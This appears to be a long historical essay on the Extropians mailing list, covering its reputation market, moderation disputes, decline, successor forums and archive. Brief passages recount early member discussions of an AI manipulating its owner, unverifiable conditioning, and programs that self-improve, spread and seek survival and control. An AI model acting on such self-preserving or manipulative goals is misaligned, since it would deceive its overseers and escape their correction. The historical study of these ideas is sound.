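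The reputation market was called the Hawthorne Exchange, or HEx, after Brian Holt Hawthorne, who ran it. Members registered a name, issued shares in it, and traded them by email for an invented currency, the thorne. They could also trade shares in topics and in celebrities who were not on the list. The exchange posted a report every night. These are some of the prices from the report in *Extropians Digest* (1993) for 26 July.

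| Symbol | Last price in thornes | Shares outstanding | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEX (the exchange itself) | 100 | 3,168 | 316,800 |
| TCMAY (Timothy May) | 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| HFINN (Hal Finney) | 10 | 1,005 | 10,050 |
| MORE (Max More) | 1.50 | 3,500 | 5,250 |
| DRXLR (Eric Drexler) | 2 | 2,246 | 4,492 |
| VINGE (Vernor Vinge) | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| AI | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |

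Shares in the exchange made up about three quarters of the value of the whole market, 418,878 thornes. May's reputation was worth more in total than Finney's, but May later admitted to driving up his own price. He used his first allotment of thornes to buy his own shares, then paid another member 15 real dollars for thornes and bought more shares. When he left the list, he had the largest portfolio.

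Nick Szabo complained in mid-July that prices reflected "price-fixing skill" and had almost nothing to do with reputation. Metzger replied that the problem was a lack of trading, because most people still owned nearly all of their own shares. His own shares show how little a price could mean. He had issued a million, but only 66 were outstanding, and the most recent sale was at 25 thornes. To comply with new regulations, he was offering about 300,000 more, which at that price would have cost 7.5 million thornes, eighteen times the value of everything on the exchange.

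The regulations embarrassed some people. Craig Presson hoped that the market would not "evolve our own SEC", the American stock market regulator. The two Goebel brothers had openly pushed up prices to expose the weakness, and one of them thought nobody would have listened if they had only described it. Hawthorne said he had drafted the regulations before their experiment. Szabo advertised a newsletter of market tips at 100 thornes an issue.

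A larger market would have been harder to manipulate, but no event could have shown that its prices were wrong. Hanson's idea futures were bets on factual questions, which pay out when someone learns the answer, whereas a share in Finney's reputation paid only what the next buyer would give for it. The exchange was still reporting prices two weeks later, in *Extropians Digest* (1993), for 9 August, and May's portfolio suggests that it lasted at least until January. By 1997 he was describing it as a finished experiment.

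### The rules of 1996 and 1998

The welcome message of October 1996 still mentioned a "private legal code", but by then it consisted of one judge, the list administrator, and an adjudicator who heard appeals. Subscribers had to avoid long quotations, "me-too" messages and insults. Someone who had been insulted could ignore the insult, answer privately or make a formal complaint. Defending one's honour in public was an offence, and so was posting to set the record straight. The message also warned subscribers that anyone might read or forward what they wrote.

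Greg Burch's rules of August 1998 dropped the language of private law. Under them, the Institute owned the list and could remove anyone without notice, but as a courtesy it would try to follow a procedure. Complainants had to identify the offending message and certify that they had tried to settle the matter privately. The loser could appeal to a panel of Institute members who were not officers or directors, if Burch and his colleagues could find enough volunteers.

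### How members argued

List members usually replied by copying a post and answering it a few lines at a time, which could be very effective. In July 1993 Hans Moravec sent the list a chapter called "The Age of Robots", and Hanson copied about a dozen passages and objected to most of them. Moravec expected superintelligent foresight to settle most conflicts by compromise, but Hanson asked whether stupidity was really the cause of war. Moravec also predicted that laws built into robot companies would keep them serving people on Earth, while superintelligences in space would devour their slower neighbours. Hanson asked why people who could impose such laws on Earth could not also impose them in space, and he saw no reason why the laws should survive on Earth if competition would destroy them in space.

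The same method could also ruin a discussion. *Extropians Digest* (1993) for 1 August has a long quarrel about the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer following rules for handling Chinese symbols would not thereby understand Chinese. Tim Starr agreed with Searle. Dave Krieger had written that parts of a mind were unlikely to program themselves, and had explained why. Starr quoted the first sentence without the explanation and asked whether Krieger simply couldn't imagine such a thing. Krieger called this dishonest and left the debate. Starr apologised publicly and said he had cut the explanation because he had not yet worked out his objection to it.

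Members also liked to make their reasoning easy to attack. In the argument over bombing laboratories, Finney numbered his assumptions, which gave Molloy separate points to answer. Stating a probability helped in the same way, even if it was not well founded. Yudkowsky gave the Sysop a 30 per cent probability, and den Otter then had a figure to challenge.

List members used bets to try to settle disputes that argument could not. Cromwell called bets a common way to end a standoff, because they forced someone to look up the evidence. May remembered most challenges fizzling out in arguments over the terms and who would hold the money, though he recalled one fairly good example involving Hanson. He had refused to judge a dispute about quantum computers because he thought they would have no practical interest "in this century or the next". In August 2000 the list had a thread called "IBM Unveils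 Quantum Computer", so a bet with clear terms on whether anyone would build one might have been worthwhile.

Members were less consistent in their suspicion of authority. In 2000 Hanson mocked Yudkowsky's trust in benevolent scientists. But when James Donald criticised Drexler's molecular bearings in 1993, Metzger answered that Drexler had devoted years to the subject and that Donald did not seem to understand it. Members were most suspicious when someone proposed giving some of them power over the rest. Vita-More had objected to Yudkowsky's plan for three judges partly because it placed "one person above another".

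### Guns, June 1999

The proposal for three judges came out of a February 1999 thread called "Can we please dekookify the list?" Brian Atkins offered the Institute at least $10,000 a year for five years if it could improve the discussion. He suggested links at the bottom of each post that let readers vote to end a thread or remove a "kook". Newstrom preferred to send off-topic posts to a second list, and thought software could pick them out by keywords such as "guns", "CIA" and "UFO".

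Lee Daniel Crocker argued for "continued anarchy". He compared protection from kooks to the overuse of antibiotics, which leaves people less able to resist infection and breeds tougher germs. If there had to be limits, he wanted them on volume rather than content, with some space for everyone and more for popular writers. Atkins replied that this made sense but still promised to send a cheque the next day.

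By early June, guns dominated the discussion. In a thread called "Yeah, guns and guns and guns and guns", a member named Dwayne wrote that letting everyone do as they liked benefited only the rich, who could afford protection, and that this seemed to be the motive behind libertarianism. Another member replied that remarks like these showed why the subject divided people so deeply. In a post headed "Not another flamewar" on 4 June, Mark Phillips discussed the case for letting people carry handguns.

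More announced on 9 June that Burch would make a ruling. Yudkowsky welcomed this and asked Burch to explain his reasons in general terms so that the Institute could reuse the ruling on other subjects. The next morning Burch banned discussion of guns for two weeks, starting just after midnight on Saturday 12 June. Anyone who raised the subject would lose their subscription for three months.

At 12.46 that Saturday morning, Raymond Van De Walker joked that he wanted "a gun that shoots ethical flechettes". Three days later Newstrom publicly regretted that the list would be without Van De Walker's interesting posts until September. Burch had announced the ban's starting time in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time, so strictly speaking the joke came fifteen minutes before the ban began.

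Burch took several days to decide. He called the posts by Newstrom and another member an indictment, and Newstrom complained that Burch was turning simple moderation into a "full-blown court drama". On 18 June Burch defended the delay. He wrote that he and More could do what they liked with the Institute's property, but people would leave if they used that power unfairly. He had therefore considered the purpose of the ban and what each offender had known and intended. He also compared Newstrom's complaint to the old English custom of private prosecution, which was about all that remained of privately produced law. More had approved a decision, and Burch promised to announce it that evening.

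The feud continued after the ban. The index for August 2000 has threads on gun laws and "gun issue trolling", and in January 2001 Michael Butler called the fight between Michael Lorrey and Joe Dees "a set-piece by now". Butler still thought the topic mattered, because how people dealt with guns might show how they would deal with molecular machines and self-directed evolution.

### Complaints and the AI debates

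While Burch was considering his verdict, people in the "Nextropians" threads were asking why the list's best writers had left. Burch thought many early members were too busy. Tom Bell denied there had ever been a golden age. He remembered "a bad infection of argumentative and poorly-informed subscribers" in the early 1990s, and said that someone the Institute had expelled apparently came back under several pseudonyms. He also thought the early list had probably not had bigger names, since many of its well-known members were not yet famous.

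The surviving digests support him. On 16 July 1993 Hanson asked members to name the biggest problems future technology might cause. His own suggestions included grey goo, wage competition from uploads, and "insolent AI". Ten days later, under the same subject line, two members were discussing what to do if federal agents came to their houses, and whether to shoot back.

The digest that carried the quarrel over Searle also has a good discussion of how to control an artificial mind. Edgar Swank thought that making its owner happy was a dangerous goal for a robot and that following orders would be safer. The owner could then order the robot to say whether it had been manipulating him. Peter McCluskey expected the first AIs to come from neural networks and evolution, or from uploading, and could not think how anyone would verify that their conditioning had worked. Leitl raised much the same problem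 in September 2000. The earlier exchange was private, so newer members could not easily find it and build on it.

Turnover made the repetition worse. Burch noted in February 1999 that more people were subscribing than before, but more were also leaving. AI was also only one of many topics. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, counts 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. Perhaps a dozen of its several hundred subject lines concern artificial minds or the Singularity. Others concern soy, Concorde and goats whose milk contains a material like steel.

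The rules could do little about this because they mostly dealt with manners. They banned taunts and sarcasm but did not require anyone to answer an objection or stay on the question, as Hanson found when he tried to focus the debate with Vinge. One rule in the 1996 welcome message probably did harm by saying that the list was not a place for "debating the basics", such as arguing for socialised medicine. People inclined to favour state regulation had little reason to stay, which may be part of why members said so little in 2000 about inspecting or licensing AI laboratories.

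In June 1999, More considered stronger measures. He suggested moving discussion to web boards, reviving a separate list for essays, and perhaps closing the main list while the Institute decided what it was for. Daniel Ust proposed a limit of three posts a day and five kilobytes a post, about twice the average length in the figures Wilson forwarded in 1994. The limit would have slowed the people arguing about guns without anyone having to judge what they wrote, but it would also have slowed Yudkowsky and Leitl, who were answering each other within two hours when they argued about bombing laboratories.

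## How the list declined and where its debates went

Max More talked of closing the list in June 1999, but it stayed open and got busier over the next two and a half years. Complaints about its decline were already years old. On Christmas Eve 1996, Damien Sullivan looked through unread list mail from three years before. The subject lines he copied into *META: Ye Olde Liste, Subject Headers* (Sullivan 1996) include "Will Jupiter Brains consider us lunch?" (a Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet) and "The decline and fall of the extropians list".

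### Counting the messages

The public archive numbers its pages in the order the messages arrived, so the difference between two page numbers shows roughly how many messages were sent between two dates. Sullivan's post is number 4,620, and Joseph Sterlynne's post of New Year's Day 2000 is number 49,959. The figures below are rounded and are reliable only if the numbering has no large gaps.

| Period | Messages | Messages a day |
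| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 July to 24 December 1996 | 4,600 | 30 |
| To 15 January 1998 | 15,100 | 39 |
| To 7 December 1998 | 10,300 | 32 |
| To 1 January 2000 | 19,900 | 51 |
| 2000 | 24,200 | 66 |
| 2001 | 24,700 | 68 |
| January to October 2002 | 16,400 | 55 to 60 |
| extropy-chat, October 2003 to 3 May 2006 | 26,600 | 28 |

Traffic more than doubled between 1996 and 2001, then fell by about 15 per cent in 2002, nine years after somebody first announced the list's decline. After the move to extropy-chat, members posted at less than half the 2001 rate. The old and new archives together hold about 256,000 messages, of which about 130,000 come from the old list. Roughly 100,000 date from the two decades after May 2006, or about 14 a day, and the list was still running in 2026.

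### Noise, politics and departures

The angriest complaints came when the list was at its busiest. In April 2001 Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute wrote that one of his favourite lists had become "little more than a current events chat list". As evidence, his post *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians* (Atkins 2001) listed about two dozen subject lines each from 1996 and 2001. Those from 1996 included "The Great Filter" and "The SI That Ate Chicago", and those from 2001 included "Gun Control & Crime" and "Dead Chickens: The Cluck Stops Here". The comparison favours 1996, because he took that year's examples from the weeks when Hanson and Clemmensen were arguing about self-improving machines. He admitted that the list still had plenty of good threads. Another member, Neal Blaikie, had told him to ignore the posts he disliked or start his own list.

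On 5 October 2001, Anders Sandberg posted nothing himself and sorted the day's 117 messages by how much they had to do with extropian ideas. He counted 9 that clearly did, 22 that were somewhat related, and 83 about politics, terrorism, religion, word meanings, technical details and banter (Sandberg 2001, *META: List Focus*). These figures add up to 114, not 117. It bothered him that he could have read nearly all the political opinions on any other mailing list, though he had no objection to politics as such. He also noticed that many of the most extropian posts were copies of posts from elsewhere. The next day's messages included one by Jaron Lanier, a leading critic of the group, which Sandberg said would have made his top category.

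Sandberg allowed for the fact that this was a single day, less than four weeks after the September 11 attacks. It was also Robert Bradbury's birthday, and he pointed out that some of the noise was people congratulating him. But the index for August 2000 shows that AI was already a small part of the list before the attacks and most of the complaints.

Bradbury had stopped receiving the list by email at least a year earlier because deleting the messages was too much trouble. Friends he referred to the list soon unsubscribed for the same reason. In *Re: META: List Focus*, Bradbury (2001) wanted something closer to Slashdot, a technology news site where moderators marked comments up or down. The list already had a web forum with a rating function, but he couldn't get the function to work and doubted that enough people used the forum for ratings to help.

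Members also disagreed about whether the list was too libertarian or not libertarian enough. In October 2001 Russell Whitaker set up a separate list for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings". In *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*, More (2001) was happy for him to do so but refused to let him use the Institute's initials in the name. Vita-More later called it a mistake to describe the movement as libertarian, since some extropians were Republicans, Democrats or uninterested in politics. Shortly afterwards, on 31 December, a member called Randall wrote that the combination of transhumanism and libertarianism had attracted him in the first place.

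James Rogers, who knew many old members in person, thought the main problem was the loss of longtime regulars. In May 2002 he wrote in *Past Extropians* (Rogers, 2002) that almost no "Old Guard Extropian Scholars" still took part. When he joined, a core of regulars had steered discussions towards extropian subjects, and newcomers had learned from them. Without the regulars, newcomers saw little that was extropian and had little reason to stay. He thought the old members were too busy, found the list not worth reading, or both, and that some people had learned what it could teach them and "graduated". Rogers left a month later. The first reason he gave was that two technology businesses were taking up most of his time.

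His account fits the numbers better than noise alone does. Noise had bothered people since 1993, yet traffic kept rising. Traffic can stay high for a while after a list loses its best writers, because the people arguing about guns keep posting. The two causes also reinforced each other, since the list got noisier each time a regular left over the noise.

### Specialist and rival lists

Members had been starting other lists for years. In January 1998 Wei Dai announced one about the idea that all possible universes exist. That September, during the debate with Vinge, Mitchell Porter opened one on the nature of superintelligence. He announced it in reply to den Otter's plan to get rich and set up a research facility, which den Otter (1998) quotes in *Singularity mailing list*. *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)* records that as early as August 1996 Eugene Leitl was surprised at how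 little the members discussed technology, and that More answered that the topics came and went.

The Institute considered splitting its own list as well. In May 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (More 1998) announced an open list for everyone and a members-only list where nobody would have to debate the basics. A year later More asked for help dividing the discussion by subject, and he found it hard to say whether technology needed one list or several. Sullivan had given a good argument against dividing by subject in 1996. He did not have time to follow separate lists on cryonics, cryptography, space and the rest, and he liked having one place where the subjects alternated.

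*LIST: Singularitarians*, an announcement apparently written by Yudkowsky, opened a more exclusive list on 11 April 1999. He approved each subscription himself. Applicants he did not know had to send their intended first post, some information about themselves, or a reason he should beg them to join. SL4, which Yudkowsky started in 2000, also specialised in the Singularity. Its name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised to rate how startling ideas about the future are.

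In its first year or two, SL4 probably didn't take the AI debates away from the Extropians list. In September and October 2000, Yudkowsky, Leitl, Hanson and Finney were arguing on the Extropians list about friendly machines and bombing laboratories, and total traffic rose slightly in 2001. In May 2002 Yudkowsky was still trying to liven up the old list. He had enjoyed SL4's monthly online chats, so he declared an "unauthorized" one for the Extropians (Yudkowsky, 2002, *CHAT*). By October the Extropians were holding chats on the last Saturday of every month (Astralos, 2002, *#Extropy Chat*).

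The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and David Pearce had founded, competed for members, but its people also posted to the Extropians list to reach an audience. In April 2003, James Hughes (2003) posted the programme of a transhumanist conference, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*. The next message in the archive has the subject "IRAQ: Predictable catastrophes of human stupidity".

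### Wei Dai's route

Two years before SL4 existed, Dai was already posting much of his best work to a specialist list instead of the Extropians list. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists 22 threads that he started on the Extropians list, half of them in his first six months there. In one thread, *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) invited members to join his new list about possible universes. The timeline has 21 entries for the new list in 1998 and 1999, and only seven for the old one. His questions about probability and copied people, which he had first put to the Extropians, now mostly went to the new list.

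SL4 had a similar effect later. Dai used both lists for a time, but took different subjects to each. His first SL4 thread, "supergoal stability" in May 2002, was about whether an AI would keep its goals. He had started 14 threads there by September 2008, including one on the direction of the Singularity Institute and one on proving one's source code to others. His last three threads on the Extropians list, all from 2003, were "IRAQ: cost of inspections", "a market approach to terrorism" and "a simulated utilitarian".

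In April 2009 he began writing for LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that Yudkowsky had just opened. By the end of that year he had published 24 posts, more than the number of threads he had started in six years on the Extropians list. The posts included one on a new decision theory, one on the moral status of identical copies, and one on cooperation between AIs. In March 2010 he introduced LessWrong to the members of the mailing list about possible universes, telling them that their interests overlapped with those of people who discussed the Singularity.

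Dai kept thinking about the same problems and took each to wherever people would discuss it properly, rather than abandoning the Extropians for one successor. But one prolific writer cannot represent 2,000 people, and the timeline leaves out most of his replies.

### The move to extropy-chat

The original list stopped in 2003. A member who posted to both lists remembers "technical hiccups", after which the same people moved to a new platform. The official archive of the new list, extropy-chat, starts in October of that year. The original list's setup had become more complicated in April 2002, when McFadzean connected it to a web board so that posts to either appeared on both, and gave a board account to everyone who had ever posted (*ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, McFadzean, 2002).

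The member who remembers the move calls the new list canonical "in practically every sense", and suggests comparing its first posters with those on the old list. His case for continuity is good. But the decline in traffic suggests that many people did not follow or had less to say, and Dai's timeline shows no threads on extropy-chat. The list may have kept its community but stopped being the main place where that community argued.

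In *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, posted to the new list on 3 May 2006, Vita-More (2006) wrote that the board had voted unanimously to close the Institute. She said its mission was "essentially completed" and its website would become a library. She wanted the next effort to go into the Proactionary Principle, More's proposal that people weigh the costs of restricting a technology as well as its risks. The list continued without the Institute under the name ExI-Chat.

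Some members later found the list too polite. Turing Church describes an offshoot called Extropolis, where personal attacks and political campaigning were welcome. One of its founders compared it to a "rough country-western bar next to the nice restaurant". In a 1997 post, *Re: META: future list infrastructure*, Max More had predicted that an "untamed and unmoderated list" would probably always have a place.

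Blogs are a poor explanation for the first drop in traffic. When Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, extropy-chat had already been at its lower rate for over two years. Blogs may well have contributed to the later fall from 28 messages a day to about 14.

### What the later forums kept

The clearest example of a debate that continued beyond the list is Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about fast takeoffs, which they resumed on Overcoming Bias in 2008 with many of the same premises as ten years before. One person who was on the list in the late 1990s and later joined LessWrong says that LessWrong grew out of discussions that began among the Extropians.

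It is harder to tell whether the blogs' habits came from the list. Readers of both blogs put probabilities on their opinions, offered bets, and answered one another passage by passage, as the Extropians had. Hanson and Yudkowsky had done these things on the list for years, so they probably brought some of the habits with them. But Yudkowsky also drew heavily on psychologists' research into errors of judgment, and readers could have learned from that research to state and test their confidence.

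The newer forums handled politics differently. In *Politics Is the Mind-Killer*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky (2007) advised writers to avoid examples from current politics, because readers would defend their side instead of thinking. LessWrong adopted this as a norm. Extropians who remembered the gun ban of 1999 would have understood the reason for it, although the same problem occurs on almost any forum.

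Yudkowsky also lost patience with light moderation. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die by Pacifism* (2009), he argued on LessWrong that good online communities die mostly because they refuse to defend themselves against bad contributors. He had held a similar view since at least February 1999, when he proposed three prominent Extropians as judges of newcomers' posts. Instead of using judges, LessWrong let readers vote on every post and comment. This was close to what Bradbury had wanted in 2001, but the resemblance is coincidental, since the site's first software was a modified copy of Reddit's.

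These changes had drawbacks. On the Extropians list, posts from someone with an unpopular view reached every subscriber, just as Hanson's did. Voting hides bad posts, but it can also hide good ones that most readers dislike. And a forum that avoids politics has trouble discussing whether governments should inspect or license AI laboratories, a subject the Extropians had also neglected, for the opposite reason.

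### The dispute over inheritance

Admirers and critics of the Extropians often agree that the group's ideas spread. Maxwell Tabarrok's *a double feature on the extropians* (2023) credits them with influencing much of today's online intellectual culture, especially effective altruism (a movement to do good as efficiently as possible) and the rationalist community around LessWrong.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the seven movements that the acronym stands for, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They argued that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do almost any mental task, comes largely from these movements, and that the movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics.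 In their view, the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive in the effort to build such machines, the results harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility. They also argued that nobody can test a system for safety without first defining what it is for, and recommended building tools for particular tasks instead.

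Some of the list's history supports them. Yudkowsky, a former member, helped connect the large AI company DeepMind with its early investor Peter Thiel. Men far outnumbered women on the list. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list a racist email claiming that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in January 2023.

Critics had made a narrower version of the complaint long before. *superlative summary* (2007), a page on the blog Amor Mundi, lists a critic's objections to transhumanists, with answers in brackets. One objection is that the Extropians were to blame for the movement's libertarian dogmatism, and the respondent agrees that libertarian ideologues were common and frustrating. The respondent also largely accepts the objection that transhumanists underestimated how much of the important technology would come from ordinary companies, universities and governments.

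That second concession is awkward for Gebru and Torres. Much of today's AI came from researchers in university and company laboratories who did not need the list's encouragement. The field had aimed at human-level machines since the 1950s, long before the list began, though the Extropians may have made that goal more exciting to some founders and investors.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier form of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the argument treats very different movements as one and ignores a long left-wing tradition of hoping for radical technology. Hughes had criticised the Extropians' libertarianism in 2002, so he was not defending them out of loyalty.

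Another common reply is that many people from this circle came to oppose building such systems. Yudkowsky now wants an international ban backed by force, and Leitl wanted to stop some AI research as early as 2000. This is good evidence that the circle did not share one attitude to AI. It is weaker evidence against the claim of influence, because Yudkowsky spent years urging people to build a superintelligence before he decided that they shouldn't, and not everyone he had persuaded changed their mind with him.

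The claim that today's systems inherited the list's faults needs separate evidence. A language model can pick up prejudices from its training text, whether or not the list influenced its developers. To blame the Extropians for a particular harm, a critic would have to trace a company's decision back to their ideas and show that a company without that history would have decided differently.

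## What survives of the archive and what it can prove

Anyone tracing an idea back to the Extropians has to rely on the messages that survive. The public archive opened in July 1996, so it misses the list's first five years. Copies of the later messages also have faults that can mislead readers about who wrote a message and when.

### The missing years

On 3 August 1996 More told the list that there was no archive for its first five years. He suggested that people add their own best posts to the new archive if anyone they quoted agreed, but he thought most would find this too much hassle. The day before, Freeman (1996) had written in *History/archive of list* that anyone who put the private posts online would need permission from "a ton of people" or would get blamed by them. He concluded that anything of value in those posts was "essentially lost". He had once asked why the list was private,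 and someone who knew refused to tell him but mentioned AMIX, a defunct online market for information. Freeman guessed that somebody had tried to sell the list's messages there.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky compared the loss of the early posts to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More told him the same day to relax, because he had practically everything posted since the list began and thought at least a couple of other people did too. When More said in 1996 that there was no archive, he probably meant only that there was none open to the public.

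Nobody seems to have released More's collection. Turing Church quotes Finney as saying in 2006 that much of the early discussion was lost and that he doubted anyone could ever restore it. In 2012 Muehlhauser called getting permission from everyone involved "a nearly impossible task".

Some fragments of the list are public. A few digests from July and August 1993 are online, members forwarded several messages to Cypherpunks in 1994, and Damien Sullivan's post of 24 December 1996 preserves some old subject lines. The Institute's magazine also survives. A LessWrong user called Deku-shrub collected most of the issues from 1988 to 1996, and Turing Church now has scans of all seventeen, though some are not searchable. The magazine shows what members thought was worth printing, but much less of how they argued.

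Even a few fragments from outside the public archive can change the history. Without them, nobody could trace Hanson's worry about "insolent AI" back to 1993.

### The copies

The original archive was on David McFadzean's server, which was configured to keep search engines from indexing the posts, so they did not appear in Google. Wei Dai noticed this in 2012 while commenting on Muehlhauser's history of early ideas about AI risk. He made a copy, hosted it on GitHub, and said he would submit it to Google. He also asked why Muehlhauser had described everything before 1998 as private when the archive included posts from 1996 and 1997, which meant Muehlhauser's date was off by about a year and a half.

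Dai's copy ends about a year and a half before the official archive of extropy-chat begins in October 2003. A separate GitHub collection named Extropians covers 1996 to 2003. A mirror at diyhpl.us has some posts in two formats. One gives all times in Mountain time and the other uses the sender's own time zone, so a reader has to convert them before working out who answered whom.

The searchable explorer launched with the original list's messages, about 130,000 of them, and its maker later added extropy-chat. It groups messages by thread and author, and maps them so that those on similar subjects appear near each other. But its tags depend on keywords, and it cannot search by meaning. Someone who searches for "recursive self-improvement" could miss the September 1996 argument, in which members called it "self-augmentation". Most of the links in the old posts are dead, so the explorer lets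 readers look for a saved copy of each linked page.

### Lost names and wrong dates

In one text copy of the archive, the post of 2 October 2000 that lists the assumptions behind Leitl's fear of AI has no sender. Molloy's reply, about an hour later, names Hal Finney. Samantha Atkins's reply that evening includes Finney's email address and quotes the word "trajectory", which is missing from the copy of the original post. A post by Bostrom from August 1996 is also missing its sender and a word. In both posts the missing word stood alone on its line, so a program that tidied the text probably deleted very short lines. The original archive may not have had this fault.

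A search for Bostrom under only one first name would miss some of the evidence. One reply calls him Niklas, he signed a post two days later as Nicholas, and he later became known as Nick.

Dates in the archive can also be wrong. Sarah Marr's reply to Bostrom is dated nineteen hours before the post it quotes, presumably because one of their computers had the wrong date. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, lists messages dated from July 1996 to 7 February 2036. The counter in a common system for setting computer clocks over the internet will return to zero on that last date, so the computer that sent the 2036 message had probably received a blank time. The archive numbers its pages in the order messages arrived, which helps to catch such errors.

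A complete copy of the archive would still leave out private mail, such as the opinions of conference speakers that More asked for in 2001. The journalist Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. Their public argument in December 1998 may therefore be only part of what they said to each other about the morality of superintelligence.

### Bostrom's 1996 email

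A message about race drew the most public attention to the archive. In August 1996 members were discussing whether it was good to offend people. Musick (1996), in *Offending People's Minds*, explained that by offending people he meant stating ideas bluntly, not insulting anyone. Bostrom, who was 23, replied that he had always liked this way of speaking. His example was a crude sentence claiming that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said he did not dislike black people, and used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to understand the sentence.

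Other members objected at the time. Marr argued that nobody could be "uncompromisingly objective" while trying to provoke repugnance. A week later, Eric Watt Forste told Bostrom that he would get trouble if he insisted on speaking in ways he knew people would misunderstand.

Bostrom had sent the message about a month after the public archive opened, so the old privacy rules did not cover it. It was on a public website but hard to find until Dai made his copy for search engines. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found it. According to Ough, Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish the message, and on 9 January 2023 he published it himself with an apology.

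Bostrom, in *Apology for an Old Email*, called the message disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now". He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and left whether genes also played a part to people who knew more about it. He said he had apologised in 1996, within 24 hours, and thought it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten".

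Some of the surviving posts fit this account poorly. In 1996 Bostrom wrote that he thought the claim was true. Two days later he was still defending provocative words, which he called "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August, in a passage that Forste quoted, he asked whether a critic had taken a statement about black people to mean all black people. He could have written the two later posts after apologising for the slur, so they do not show that he failed to apologise.

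Oxford condemned the views in the message, suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He returned to his job, but the university closed his institute the following April. Ough reports that Bostrom asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure and that the university said it had not. Oxford had already stopped the institute from hiring in late 2020.

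Commentators disagreed about how much the message should count. *I support Bostrom*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that it was not useful to judge him by an email he had sent as a student decades earlier. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* focused more on the apology, which it said had damaged the institute's relations with the university, staff and funders. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* rejected a colleague's defence that standards of offensiveness had changed. It quoted Linsey McGoey, who wrote in *Jacobin* that the main problem was "the worldview underlying it", not the style. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* linked the message to an older complaint that longtermism is eugenicist. Critics making that complaint had cited Bostrom's published concern about "dysgenic pressures".

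The 1996 posts are good evidence of what Bostrom wrote and defended at 23. They are much weaker evidence of what he believed in 2023, and they cannot show what other longtermists believe. Critics need later writings on either question, such as the apology and the published work that Vice mentions.

### What a date can prove

A reader who searches more than a hundred thousand messages for something shocking or prophetic will probably find it. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) described a similar bias in the press. A reporter's article said futurists rarely worried about exactly when their predictions would happen, even though More had refused to tell her when a breakthrough in life extension would come. Hanson thought extreme claims got the coverage, while academics erred in the other direction by saying only what they could support.

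A reliably dated post shows that somebody had made an argument by that date, but not that the argument was new. Muehlhauser's timeline includes earlier versions of several arguments from the list and the debate with Vinge.

| Later argument | Earlier version |
| --- | --- |
| Clemmensen, 1996: a program improves itself and spreads through a network | *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan |
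| Vinge, 1998: two countries race to build a superhuman mind | *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: hurry AI to escape other dangers | Hans Moravec, 1988 |
| Yudkowsky, 2000: a single mind governs everyone | Cade, 1966, who predicted a machine-run dictatorship over the whole Earth |
| Den Otter, 2000: a mind with goals will seek survival and control | *The Adolescence of P-1*, whose program learns to protect itself and acquire resources |

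These ideas are similar but not identical. Cade, for example, warned of a dictatorship, while Yudkowsky hoped for a protector. Members of the list may have known some of the earlier versions. Its welcome message recommended Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), but this does not establish that Yudkowsky took his argument from the book. People also reach the same conclusion independently. Muehlhauser thought a history of these ideas could help show how often this happens and reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

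The archive also cannot prove who invented the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky's post of March 2003 came before Bostrom's paper, but Bostrom, Sandberg or someone else could have used the example earlier in conversation or private mail.

Influence is harder still to prove, because it requires evidence that someone read an argument and changed their mind or their work because of it. A citation, like Bostrom's of Yudkowsky in 2003, is good evidence of influence. It is harder to tell whether Bostrom's objections in 1998 and 1999 helped change Yudkowsky's mind about morality, because the archive shows only that Yudkowsky could have learned from them. Influence can also be missing from the archive, since someone who read the list without posting would leave no trace in it.

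### Tabarrok's reading and the forecasts of 1995

Maxwell Tabarrok explored the archive for a 2023 essay and was constantly surprised that members in 1996 had already covered so much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The arguments between Hanson and Clemmensen support him. But the public archive only starts in 1996, so members may have begun discussing these subjects earlier.

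In a companion essay, Tabarrok graded forecasts that Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians had made in 1995, including when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be eating asteroids. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler came last. He had predicted that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The commenter asked why anyone should be interested in Drexler's current predictions about AI after such a poor record, though he gave Drexler credit for his 1986 prediction of a global hypertext system.

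The forecasts are easier to check than most of the list's arguments because they have dates. Drexler's four failed forecasts are connected, because he expected assemblers to make the other technologies much easier. If he was wrong about when assemblers would arrive, he was likely to be wrong about the rest too. His record is therefore strong evidence against his timetable for nanotechnology but weaker evidence about his judgment on other subjects.
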